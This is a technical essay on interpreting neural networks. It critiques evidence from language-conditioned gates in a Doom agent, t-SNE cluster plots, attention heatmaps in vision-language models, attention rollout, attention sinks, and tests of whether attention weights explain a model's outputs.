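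Robot policies still use multipliers of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) added FiLM to a robot policy that had trouble following language. Treating each image patch as a separate feature worked poorly, so the paper scaled each hidden unit by the same factor across all patches, as the Doom gate does with its maps. But such multipliers can add little overall. In *JEPA Dots* (2026), a robot model succeeded in 81.9% of trials both with and without FiLM over three training runs, although FiLM helped with some individual tasks. In the Doom agent, the instruction reaches the policy only through the gates, so they must matter collectively, but it is still unclear which ones matter and how.

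### From columns to claims

The heatmap supports a claim about how the network organises language. The trained encoder produces a recognisable pattern of gates for instructions that share a type, apparently also for those that share a colour, and extends this to new combinations of words. Success in training would not have shown this, because the agent with arbitrary codes succeeded on its training instructions without any such pattern.

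There is much less evidence for size. Neither the paper's discussion of the heatmap nor the slides identify a dimension for tall, short, largest or smallest. The slides also have no label for keycards, the fifth type of object, which four instructions name. If the agent could find keycards, it may have used a combination of gates or low values. It may have handled pillars in the same way, with dimension 36 contributing only a little.

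The claim that the agent can "recognise" attributes is about images, so the feature maps matter more than the gates for testing it. The heatmap narrowed the search to three feature maps: 18, 8 and 36. Displaying these maps for rooms with and without armour, skull keys and pillars would have directly checked what they detect, but the paper does not include those pictures.

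## What a t-SNE plot of attention vectors shows

Chaplot and colleagues plotted the attention vectors a second time using t-SNE, which reduces each instruction's 64 numbers to a single dot on a plane. This plot no longer shows the individual gates, only which instructions lie close together.

In this plot, the attention vectors cluster by object colour (red, blue, green and yellow) and by object type. Vectors for instructions without a colour word are spread among the clusters for their types. Chaplot and colleagues write that the clusters "indicate that the model is able to recognize object attributes", because it has learned similar attention vectors for objects with similar attributes. The caption also mentions clusters by size, but the discussion does not describe any.

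This inference has two weaknesses apart from any question about images. t-SNE can show sharp clusters even when the vectors are barely clustered, and a network that has learned nothing may still produce similar vectors for instructions that share words.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. The method first converts the distances between vectors into affinities, which are high for close neighbours and low for distant points. For vectors xᵢ and xⱼ it computes

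p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every point k except i. The affinities of each point add up to 1. The scale σᵢ determines how fast they fall with distance, and each point has its own. The user picks one number, the perplexity, and the method adjusts every σᵢ until the entropy of that point's affinities equals log₂ of the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 makes the affinities as spread out as they would be over 10 equally close neighbours. A point in a crowded region therefore gets a small scale, and an isolated point gets a large one.

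For n points, t-SNE combines the two directions into Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. It then scatters n dots at random near the middle of a plane and computes their affinities with a different formula, which comes from Student's t-distribution:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

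which is zero if the two sets of affinities are identical. A pair with a high P and a low Q adds a lot to this sum, so pulling close neighbours apart costs much more than putting strangers side by side.

Switching from one formula to the other widens gaps. With σ = 1, a distance of 3 between two vectors gives exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. Before normalisation, the t-formula gives the same value only when two dots are about 9.4 apart. The method therefore creates some of the empty space between the islands in a t-SNE plot.

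### Adding a constant to every distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the plot stays the same if one adds the same constant C to every squared distance d² between the vectors. The proof is short:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This is true for any σᵢ, so the same perplexity gives the same scales as before. The affinities P therefore do not change, and t-SNE uses nothing else from the data.

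Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two vectors in the same cluster and 9 between vectors in different clusters. The silhouette score is a common measure of separation. For each point, it equals (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated.

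| | Within a cluster (squared) | Between clusters (squared) | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 | 101 | 109 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |

In the second row, the members of a cluster are almost as far from each other as they are from everything else. t-SNE still draws the same separate clusters for both rows when it begins from the same random start.

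Bergam and colleagues prove that even a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also constructed such data to mimic a real data set of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers, and the two plots were essentially indistinguishable. When all the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny differences among them determine the plot. They produced strikingly different plots from sets of 200 points whose squared distances varied by no more than about 1%.

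Adding a constant C to the squared distance between every two points is equivalent to giving each point its own extra axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on each of two new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. For attention vectors, this would correspond to gates that vary from one instruction to the next for reasons unrelated to colour or type. If most of the variation were of this kind, t-SNE would still display the small part that the red instructions' vectors share, and the plot would look as though those vectors contained little else.

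The exact construction may not fit inside the Doom agent. It can need n − 1 dimensions, which is 69 for the 70 instructions, but the attention vectors have only 64, each limited to values between 0 and 1. The limit on the values is less of an obstacle, because multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change the plot either. Vectors in 64 dimensions can also all be roughly equally far apart. If each gate took an independent random value between 0 and 1, the squared distances would average 10.7 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Bergam and colleagues also reduced their data to fewer dimensions before running t-SNE, a common step that breaks the exact result, and still found similar plots for inputs with very different silhouettes.

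Chaplot and colleagues probably did not plot an extreme case like this, because a network with a clear column for pillars in its heatmap has at least one gate with about the same value for all those instructions. But they conclude that the attention vectors are similar, and a t-SNE plot does not show how similar they are.

### Real clusters, hidden clusters and the order of neighbours

t-SNE would not have become a standard tool if its clusters were usually spurious. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the method recovers well-separated clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, then gave conditions under which every cluster shows up as a distinct group with high probability. The clusters must be roughly spherical, and the squared distances between them must exceed the typical ones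 within them by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

These theorems show that if the data has good clusters, t-SNE will show them. Someone looking at a plot needs the reverse, that clusters in the plot mean good clusters in the data. Arora and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about this, because it also covers clouds of points whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide. Their formal theorem also assumes a large number of points, n, and far fewer than n^(1/5) clusters. For 70 instructions, n^(1/5) is about 2.3, which is already less than the number of colours (four) or nouns (six) in the instructions.

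Real data often don't meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked Arora and colleagues' conditions on seven data sets with known clusters, and none of the sets met them. They also found five large data sets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which t-SNE did not show clusters that were plainly present in the affinities. They tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on the three smallest, and the clusters still did not appear. A set of 70 points is a very different case, but the result does mean that a t-SNE plot without clusters is weak evidence that the data have none. The attention vectors might separate tall and short objects well even if the plot mixed them together.

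The order of neighbours is safer to interpret. In Bergam and colleagues' construction, adding the constant changes how much closer one point is than another, but never which one is closer. If red instructions sit together in the plot, the most likely explanation is that their nearest neighbours in the original 64 dimensions are also red. Reducing 64 dimensions to two can still change the order, so the neighbours are worth checking directly in the original space.

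The same caution applies to the instructions without a colour word, which Chaplot and colleagues found scattered among the clusters for their types. t-SNE cannot leave a dot far from all the others, because even an isolated vector's affinities to the other points add up to 1. When Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 5,050 financial transactions, the 50 fraudulent ones ended up mixed in with the rest, even though they lay outside the bulk of the data. So it means little that "Go to the torch" landed inside some cluster, but it means more that it landed among the torches rather than the pillars, since that depends on which vectors are closest to it.

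### Shared words and untrained networks

Even if the clusters are real and the vectors for "red torch" and "red pillar" are close together in all 64 dimensions, the only reason might be that both instructions contain the word "red".

To see how much shared words alone could explain, we can leave out the network and represent each instruction as a list with a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word. The squared distance between two instructions is then the number of words that occur in only one of them. "Red torch" is at a squared distance of 2 from "green torch", 2 from "red pillar" and 4 from "green pillar". Instructions that share a colour or a type are therefore already closer than instructions that share neither. The 16 pairs that differ only in word order, such as "short red torch" and "red short torch", have identical lists.

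An untrained version of the agent's own text encoder is a fairer comparison. At each word, a GRU mixes its old summary with new content. With small random weights, it mixes the two nearly equally, so each new word roughly halves the weight of the earlier ones. The final noun then has a weight of about 1/2, the word before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8. If each word contributes a vector of length 1 and the vectors for different words point in unrelated directions, the squared distances are as follows.

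| Pair of instructions | Word list | Untrained GRU (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| short red torch, red short torch | 0 | 0.03 |
| red torch, green torch | 2 | 0.13 |
| red torch, red pillar | 2 | 0.50 |
| red torch, green pillar | 4 | 0.63 |

The random layer and the sigmoid that follow should roughly preserve these proportions. For the four instructions that combine red or green with torch or pillar, the word list has a silhouette score of 0.17 when grouped by either colour or type. The untrained GRU scores 0.53 by type and −0.19 by colour.

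This is only an estimate, but it separates two claims that Chaplot and colleagues make together. An agent would show about the same clusters by type before any training. Clusters by colour are better evidence of learning, but only if they bring different types together. If the red dots form one region that includes torches, pillars and keycards, training has probably changed the distances. An untrained encoder would also produce a small patch of red dots inside each type's cluster. The paper's description fits both arrangements. Arora and colleagues note that there is no general way to settle such questions by eye, since the same set of dots can reasonably count as one cluster or as two smaller ones.

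The yellow cluster is especially hard to interpret. Only five instructions mention yellow, and three of them end in "object".

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison with an untrained network into a general test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and redrew the maps. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps however much of the network was random. An edge detector, which uses no training or classifier, produced images that looked much like the maps from those two methods. The list of words serves the same purpose for the Doom agent as the edge detector does for a saliency map.

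Looking at the maps was not enough to detect the problem. For some methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, although the signed values in the map no longer correlated with the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues also argue that one can reject a method for a task if it ignores a change in the data that matters for that task. By this standard, t-SNE is unsuitable for judging how similar attention vectors are, because it ignores a constant added to all of them.

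*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) provides direct evidence that random text encoders preserve information about which words a sentence contains. Wieting and Kiela passed sentences through untrained encoders, then trained a simple classifier to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The classifier was right 94.1% of the time with a random LSTM and 93.5% with InferSent, a trained encoder of similar design. The trained encoders did better mainly on tasks that depended on word order. Wieting and Kiela recommend using a randomly initialised copy of one's own encoder as a baseline.

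The random encoders had some advantages over an untrained Doom agent. They used pretrained word vectors, produced vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of 64, and drew on every position in the sentence instead of only the last. A classifier can also detect a word in a vector even if the word has little effect on the distances that t-SNE uses. The result makes it likely that an untrained Doom encoder would preserve the colour word, but not that its vectors would cluster by that word.

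The groups in trained agents also seem to come largely from the words in the instructions. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the agent that read the instructions developed grouped vectors just before the gate. The agent given arbitrary codes did not, although it was equally successful.

### Two layers reading the same question

Perez and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the multipliers and shifts that their network computed for 3,000 questions about simple shapes, with separate plots for the first and last of six layers. In the first layer, questions that ask for an object's colour were close to questions about whether two objects have the same colour. In the last layer, these two kinds were farther apart, and questions about equal shape, size and material were close together. They conclude that the network learned to organise its layers by function, from low-level properties such as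 colour to high-level operations such as comparing.

Shared words cannot fully explain this pattern. Both layers compute their values from the same summary of the question, so any overlap in wording is the same for both. Two random layers would each roughly preserve the distances between summaries, so their plots would show similar groups. A change in grouping between the first layer and the last is therefore a sign of learning. This comparison isn't possible for the Doom agent, which has only one set of gates.

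Another network shows much the same progression. In *Question Guided Modular Routing Networks for Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) used each question to switch parts of an image network on or off, and plotted the switches for 500 questions of each of 13 kinds. The questions grouped by property, such as colour or material, in the earliest of four stages, and the kinds of question separated more clearly in later stages.

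All of these vectors are computed from text, so their clusters show how a network sorts questions or instructions. Using them as evidence about object attributes means measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as an error separate from chance findings. Perez and colleagues had other evidence that the multipliers affected the answers, since accuracy collapsed when they replaced the multipliers with averages. The clusters alone would not have shown this effect. A robot policy can produce clean clusters under UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, and still grasp the wrong object.

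### Testing the clusters

Most of these doubts are easy to check, because the Doom agent has only 70 attention vectors. Chaplot and colleagues do not give the perplexity or random seed of their plot, or show an untrained network for comparison.

The most useful single measure would be the silhouette score of the original 64-dimensional vectors, calculated separately for colour, type and size. It would distinguish the two rows of the earlier example, which t-SNE cannot. It would also provide a number for size, for which the paper has only a caption.

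To test whether a silhouette is higher than chance, one can shuffle the colour labels among the instructions many times and recalculate the silhouette after each shuffle. Twins such as "short red torch" and "red short torch" will almost certainly have similar vectors, so each pair should share a label in every shuffle. Otherwise, the test counts them as two independent pieces of evidence and makes the result look stronger than it is.

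Shuffling the labels tests whether chance could explain the silhouette scores, but even an untrained encoder would easily pass that test for type. The scores therefore also need to be compared with those from many untrained copies of the encoder, each with different random weights. If trained and untrained vectors both scored 0.5 by type, the type clusters would not be evidence of learning. If the trained vectors scored 0.3 by colour and the untrained ones scored below 0, training would have made the vectors cluster by colour.

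Repeating the plot with several perplexities and random starts would show which clusters are stable. The usual software has a default perplexity of 30, as Yang and colleagues note. This is large for 70 points. Twenty instructions mention red, 18 mention green, 14 mention blue and 5 mention yellow. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE gives each instruction the equivalent of 30 close neighbours, but a red instruction has only 19 other red ones, so its neighbours must include other colours. Retraining the agent from several random seeds would matter even more, since the gates of a single agent may be organised in an unusual way.

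The choice of instructions also affects what a comparison with the untrained baseline can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of Adebayo and colleagues' test depend on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation gave maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. For the Doom agent, one could add a synonym, so that "crimson torch" and "red torch" refer to the same objects. An untrained encoder would place "crimson" closer to "red" than to "green" only by chance. If training brought "crimson" closer to "red", the similarity would have to come from what the agent saw and which objects earned it a reward.

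Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, and a similar test is possible here. One could train a new agent with a random target assigned to each instruction, so that "red torch" always means the blue keycard and "red pillar" always means the green armour. If its attention vectors still clustered by colour word, the clusters would reflect the words rather than the objects.

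*The Dead Salmons* suggests further comparisons that are easy to run on a neural network, such as randomising one block at a time or using a partly trained copy. Randomising only the layer that computes the gates would show how much of the clustering was already in the GRU's summary. A partly trained copy would test the link between clusters and skill. In Chan and colleagues' rerun, the agent still reached the right object only 9% of the time after 16 million frames. If its attention vectors already formed the same clusters by then, the clusters would be poor evidence that an agent recognises anything.

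## What attention over image positions shows

Attention over image positions gives one weight for each position, and researchers usually display these weights as a heatmap on top of the image. The Doom agent's attention vector can't be displayed this way because it has no weights for positions. Unlike the agent's gates, the heatmap depends on the image as well as the words, so it can be evidence about how a model processes what is in the image. But it shows only where the model takes information from, and a claim about attributes concerns what that information is.

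### From queries and keys to a heatmap

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. An image network cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A transformer language model then processes these vectors in one sequence with the words. Suppose the question is "What colour is the car?" and one attention head is processing the word "car".

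1. The head multiplies the vector for "car" by a learned matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies the vector at each position j by two other matrices to get a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ.
2. It gives each position a score, sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key. A high score means that the key matches the query well.
3. The softmax turns the scores into weights: αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).
4. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. Another matrix transforms this sum, and the layer adds the result to the vector for "car".

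If the only positions were four patches with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, their weights would be 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

A researcher draws the heatmap by taking the weights on image positions, rescaling them, arranging them in the patch grid and stretching the grid over the picture. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same steps but first multiplies the weights by gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a change in each weight.

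The rescaling hides how much of its weight a head puts on the image. The softmax covers the text too, so a head might put 98% of its weight on words and 2% on image patches. After rescaling, its map could look just like the map of a head with 90% of its weight on the image. When Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that focus on the image in *See What You Are Told*, they first discarded any head with less than 20% of its weight there.

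### An agent that keeps only the maps

Sinha and colleagues built an early agent with maps over positions. In their 2D world, the agent sees a grid from above and receives instructions such as "Go to small red car". A GRU encodes the instruction, and five separate layers turn the result into five vectors. The agent then compares each vector V with the image features at every place p:

m(p) = Σᵢ Vᵢ xᵢ(p)

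Here xᵢ(p) is the value of feature map i at position p. The formula resembles the score between a query and a key, but there is no softmax and no weighted sum of values. The agent passes the five maps to its policy and discards the image features.

For "Go to small red car", Sinha and colleagues showed three of the attention maps. One seemed to highlight possible targets, and the other two seemed to focus on objects that were not the target. A bright region may therefore mark something for the agent to avoid.

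These maps have an advantage over a transformer's because the policy receives nothing else from the image, so they must contain any information it has about the objects in view. The agent reached its target in 92% of episodes in the 2D world. In the Doom rooms, it scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.83 on held-out instructions in easy, medium and hard mode, 10 to 15 percentage points more than the gated agent. Together, the five maps carry enough information to pick out most targets.

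A single map is still ambiguous, because each value is a sum over features. Suppose one vector gives a weight of 1 to redness and 1 to car shapes, and another gives a weight of 1 to car shapes only. In a scene with a red car, a green apple and a blue bag, the first map is 2 at the car and the second is 1, and both are 0 elsewhere. After rescaling, the two maps are identical. They would differ if the scene also contained a red apple, which would get a value of 1 in the first map and 0 in the second.

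### Finding a patch and reading from it

A transformer head adds a further ambiguity, because its queries and keys determine which patches it attends to, while its value matrix determines what information it copies from them. One head could find a red car by its colour and copy its position, while another does the reverse. If both heads put a weight of 0.8 on the car, their heatmaps are the same. A bright spot on the car is therefore consistent with a model that reads its colour, shape or position.

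*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that when VLMs described the colour and shape of several objects in turn, certain heads attended mostly to an object's patches just before the model described it. The paper calls these "feature retrieval heads" and treats the pattern as consistent with its hypothesis that they fetch the object's features. But a head that fetched only the colour or only the shape would produce the same pattern.

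Measuring attention from the attribute word seems more direct. As a baseline for its own method, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) computes how strongly a word such as "yellow" attends to the region of an object such as a car, on a scale where uniform attention gives 1/2. A high value would show that the model connects the word with that part of the image, but not that it detects yellow there, since a model would also need to attend to a blue car to check whether it is yellow.

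Comparing attention maps across instructions is more informative than looking at a single map. Suppose an image contains a red car and a blue car, and the attention peak moves from one to the other when "red" in the instruction is changed to "blue". If this happens in many images, with the cars in random places, the model must have some information that links each colour word to the right car. Even so, the attention head may copy only the car's position, and the rest of the model may not use what it copies.

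### Weight and contribution

The heatmap shows α and leaves out the values. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* rewrites the output of a head as a sum of terms αf(x), where f(x) is the value after the output matrix has transformed it. The paper then measures a position's contribution by the length of its term, ‖αf(x)‖. Suppose a head reads two patches:

| | Weight | Size of transformed value | Contribution |
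|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Patch B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

In the heatmap, patch A has nine times the weight of patch B, but patch B contributes more than five times as much.

The paper applied this measure to BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. A marker that separates two paragraphs received a lot of attention but contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight tended to give it a smaller value (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and the sizes of the values in a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. The correction therefore matters most for a few unusual positions.

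The weights can mislead in VLMs too. *Focus Matters* (2026) found that the quarter of image positions receiving the least attention influenced the output more than their small share of the weight would suggest, although they did not dominate it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between how much weight a head puts on the image and how important that head is to the output.

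Measuring length captures a value's size but ignores its direction. If two patches contribute vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions, the vectors cancel out, but the measure still ranks both patches highly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's formula avoids this by including direction. They tested how well simpler measures predicted the formula's results in a language model with 8 billion parameters. For every position after the first, the weight alone explained 45% of the variance, weight times size explained 58%, and weight times direction explained 83%. Direction mattered more than size, at least in that model. Researchers have also measured contribution shares in robot policies.

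Patches are also hard to compare with words. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that measures designed for text give biased rankings when researchers apply them directly to images. Its method first subtracts the average contribution of all image positions from each patch, and does the same for text. This leaves the part specific to each patch, which is useful for studying attributes because a contribution shared by all patches doesn't indicate the colour of one car.

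These measures describe what goes into a layer's output, but they do not show whether a patch supports the model's answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the image region with the largest weight and recorded the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should have fallen if the region had supported the answer, but on a set of questions about photographs it rose in about 40% of cases. Multiplying the weights by the size of the values did not solve the problem, because the result is still always positive. Multiplying them by their gradients, which can be negative, reduced the figure to 6%. The sign of the result shows whether a region counted for or against an answer such as "red", but not whether it did so through its colour or its shape.

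### Patches that have already mixed

A heatmap shows each attention weight over the patch it came from, which is accurate only if the vector at that position still describes that patch. Each cell of the Doom agent's feature maps responds only to a small part of the image, but a single transformer layer can move information to a position from the far side of the image. In most VLMs, the image encoder has already mixed information between patches before the language model receives them.

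Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. Each layer adds its output to the vector that was already there, so they assume that half of the new vector comes from the old one:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the vector each position had before the layer. Rollout multiplies the layers' matrices together, from the last layer back to the first.

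Suppose that after the first layer the car's position contains 60% car and 40% road, while the road's position contains 30% car and 70% road. In the second layer, a word's attention weights are 0.9 on the car's position and 0.1 on the road's.

| Position | Share from the car | Share from the road | Weight in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Road | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Excluding what the word keeps from its old vector, the car contributes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57 of the word's new vector and the road contributes 0.43. A heatmap of the second layer, however, would show 0.9 for the car and 0.1 for the road.

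Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank and measured how much the prediction changed. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, where each position still represented its own word, the correlation for the raw weights was 0.69. On a larger model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, rollout was only slightly better than the raw weights, with a correlation of 0.13 with a gradient-based measure, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights.

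Rollout doesn't assume that a position in a late layer still represents one place in the image, but it uses only the attention weights and ignores the values, so a patch with a tiny value still counts at its full weight. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of the attention matrices, not of how the model's internal state develops. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early positions in models where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as is usual for the language model in a VLM. If the image comes before the question, rollout would probably give too much weight to the patches at the top of the picture and to any text before them.

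The original validation of rollout has limits too. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that it relied on importance scores from the same network and compared rollout with few other methods. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared rollout with five other methods on a text model and found an average rank correlation of only 0.17. This is weak evidence against rollout, because most of the other methods agreed with each other even less, at 0.11. As Neely and colleagues argue, agreement between methods is not a test of quality.

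Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer, since it uses only attention weights. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* adds gradients and produces a separate map for each answer. One could then compare the patches that favour "red" with those that favour "blue", although each map would still only show locations in the image.

### Attention sinks

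Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head must put its weight somewhere even when no position contains useful information. Transformers often put it on a few positions with little relevant content, which researchers call attention sinks.

Kang and colleagues found such sinks inside images. In one VLM, the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The vectors at these positions had extreme values in the same one or two dimensions as the start-of-text marker, a well-known sink in language models. Blocking attention from the text to these patches barely changed the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of random patches caused a large drop. The sinks also contributed little by the norm-based measure. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of sinks lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of other patches.

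Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how sinks affect heatmaps in ten newer VLMs. In four of them, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude. The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so that queries matched them less well. Most of the freed attention went back to a sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

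The edit changed the maps far more than the answers. Before it, the brightest patch was never on the object the question was about. Afterwards, the brightest patch was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, and still missed it in the rest. The object had gained no attention, but the sinks were no longer brighter than it. Someone who saw only the first set of maps might have concluded that these models ignored the object, so a heatmap can also hide something the model uses.

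In three of the ten models, all from the Gemma-4 family, sinks carry values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks that form in the image network affect the answer and contain coarse information about the whole scene. Even a sink with a small value may affect the output. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the value of the first position in a language model to zero, the model became worse at predicting text. They conclude that this sink counteracts the small amounts of unwanted information that a head picks up from all other positions. Removing sinks from a map is therefore safe only after checking that the answers stay the same for the model in question.

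### Choosing heads and layers

A VLM with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 attention maps for every word, and a published figure usually shows one of them or an average. Suppose one head in a layer puts a weight of 0.8 on the car, and the other 31 put 0.8 on a sink and nothing on the car. Averaged over the layer, the weight is 0.025 on the car and 0.775 on the sink. Whether the model appears to attend to the car would therefore depend on whether the figure shows that one head or the average.

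An attention map also depends on which layer it comes from. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that attention was spread almost evenly over the image in the first layer, showed no clear pattern in layers 6 to 11, and concentrated on the region containing the answer in layers 16 to 26. In *SAGE* (2026), the early and final layers attended to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt. A map from the final layer might therefore look the same for "red car" and "blue car" even if the middle layers distinguished them.

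One remedy is to choose heads by a rule. After discarding the heads that attend mostly to text, Kang and colleagues keep those that put a large share of their image attention on patches other than sinks. The maps of these heads look more relevant, and blocking their attention to the image hurt performance more than doing the same to random heads. But the heads a rule selects depend on details that are rarely reported with a figure. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of one VLM by how much attention they sent to the region a prompt asked about. The rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Measuring attention from different words or positions in the text typically reduced the overlap to 49, and changing the type of question reduced it to 55. The choice also affected how much the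 model's answers depended on the selected heads.

Subtracting a baseline is another remedy. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a search task in which the prompt names a target. For each head in a chosen band of layers, the researchers subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt from the attention from the target's name. If the name puts 0.20 on an attention sink and 0.05 on the car, and the rest of the prompt puts 0.20 and 0.01 there, the difference is 0 for the sink and 0.04 for the car. This removes attention that is the same for every word, but researchers still have to choose the band of layers, and setting negative differences to zero hides the places that get less attention from the name than from the rest of the prompt. If the target is a "red car", the result combines the effects of both words. A closer baseline for colour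 would be the same prompt with "blue" in place of "red".

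## Tests of attention as explanation in text models

Choosing better heads or subtracting a baseline can make an attention map look more sensible, but the map may still have little to do with the output. Researchers usually test for this with methods from a dispute that began in 2019 over small text classifiers, now outdated, such as networks that label film reviews as positive or negative.

In these networks, an encoder turns the words into a sequence of vectors called hidden states, h₁ to h_T. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and a final layer computes the output from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. A heatmap shades each word by its weight, which suggests that the darkest words are the reasons for the output.

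### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial search

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if an attention heatmap correctly shows which words influenced a model's output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by two other measures. These were the gradient, which estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

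On IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 for a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the text in both directions, and about 0.65 for a simple "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately. Ignoring ties, attention and gradients ranked about 69% of word pairs in the same order in the BiLSTM and 83% in the simple model. For the BiLSTM, τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.30. The BiLSTM's lowest correlations between attention and gradients, 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes, came from distinguishing baseball posts from hockey posts.

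The permutation test keeps the hidden states fixed, shuffles the weights among the words 100 times and records the median change in the output. In one scathing review, "waste" had a high weight, and the network calculated a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. The output changed just as little for many other texts with one very high weight.

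The adversarial test searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Jain and Wallace measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same output. In many texts, the JSD was close to its maximum.

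The one clear exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights did change the output for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries are almost enough to diagnose the disease.

The correlation test is the weakest of the three, given Neely and colleagues' objection to judging methods by how well they agree with each other. Their own figures make this objection less damaging to Jain and Wallace, at least for recurrent models. In a BiLSTM, the other methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with each other but only 0.18 with attention. That pattern disappeared in a transformer.

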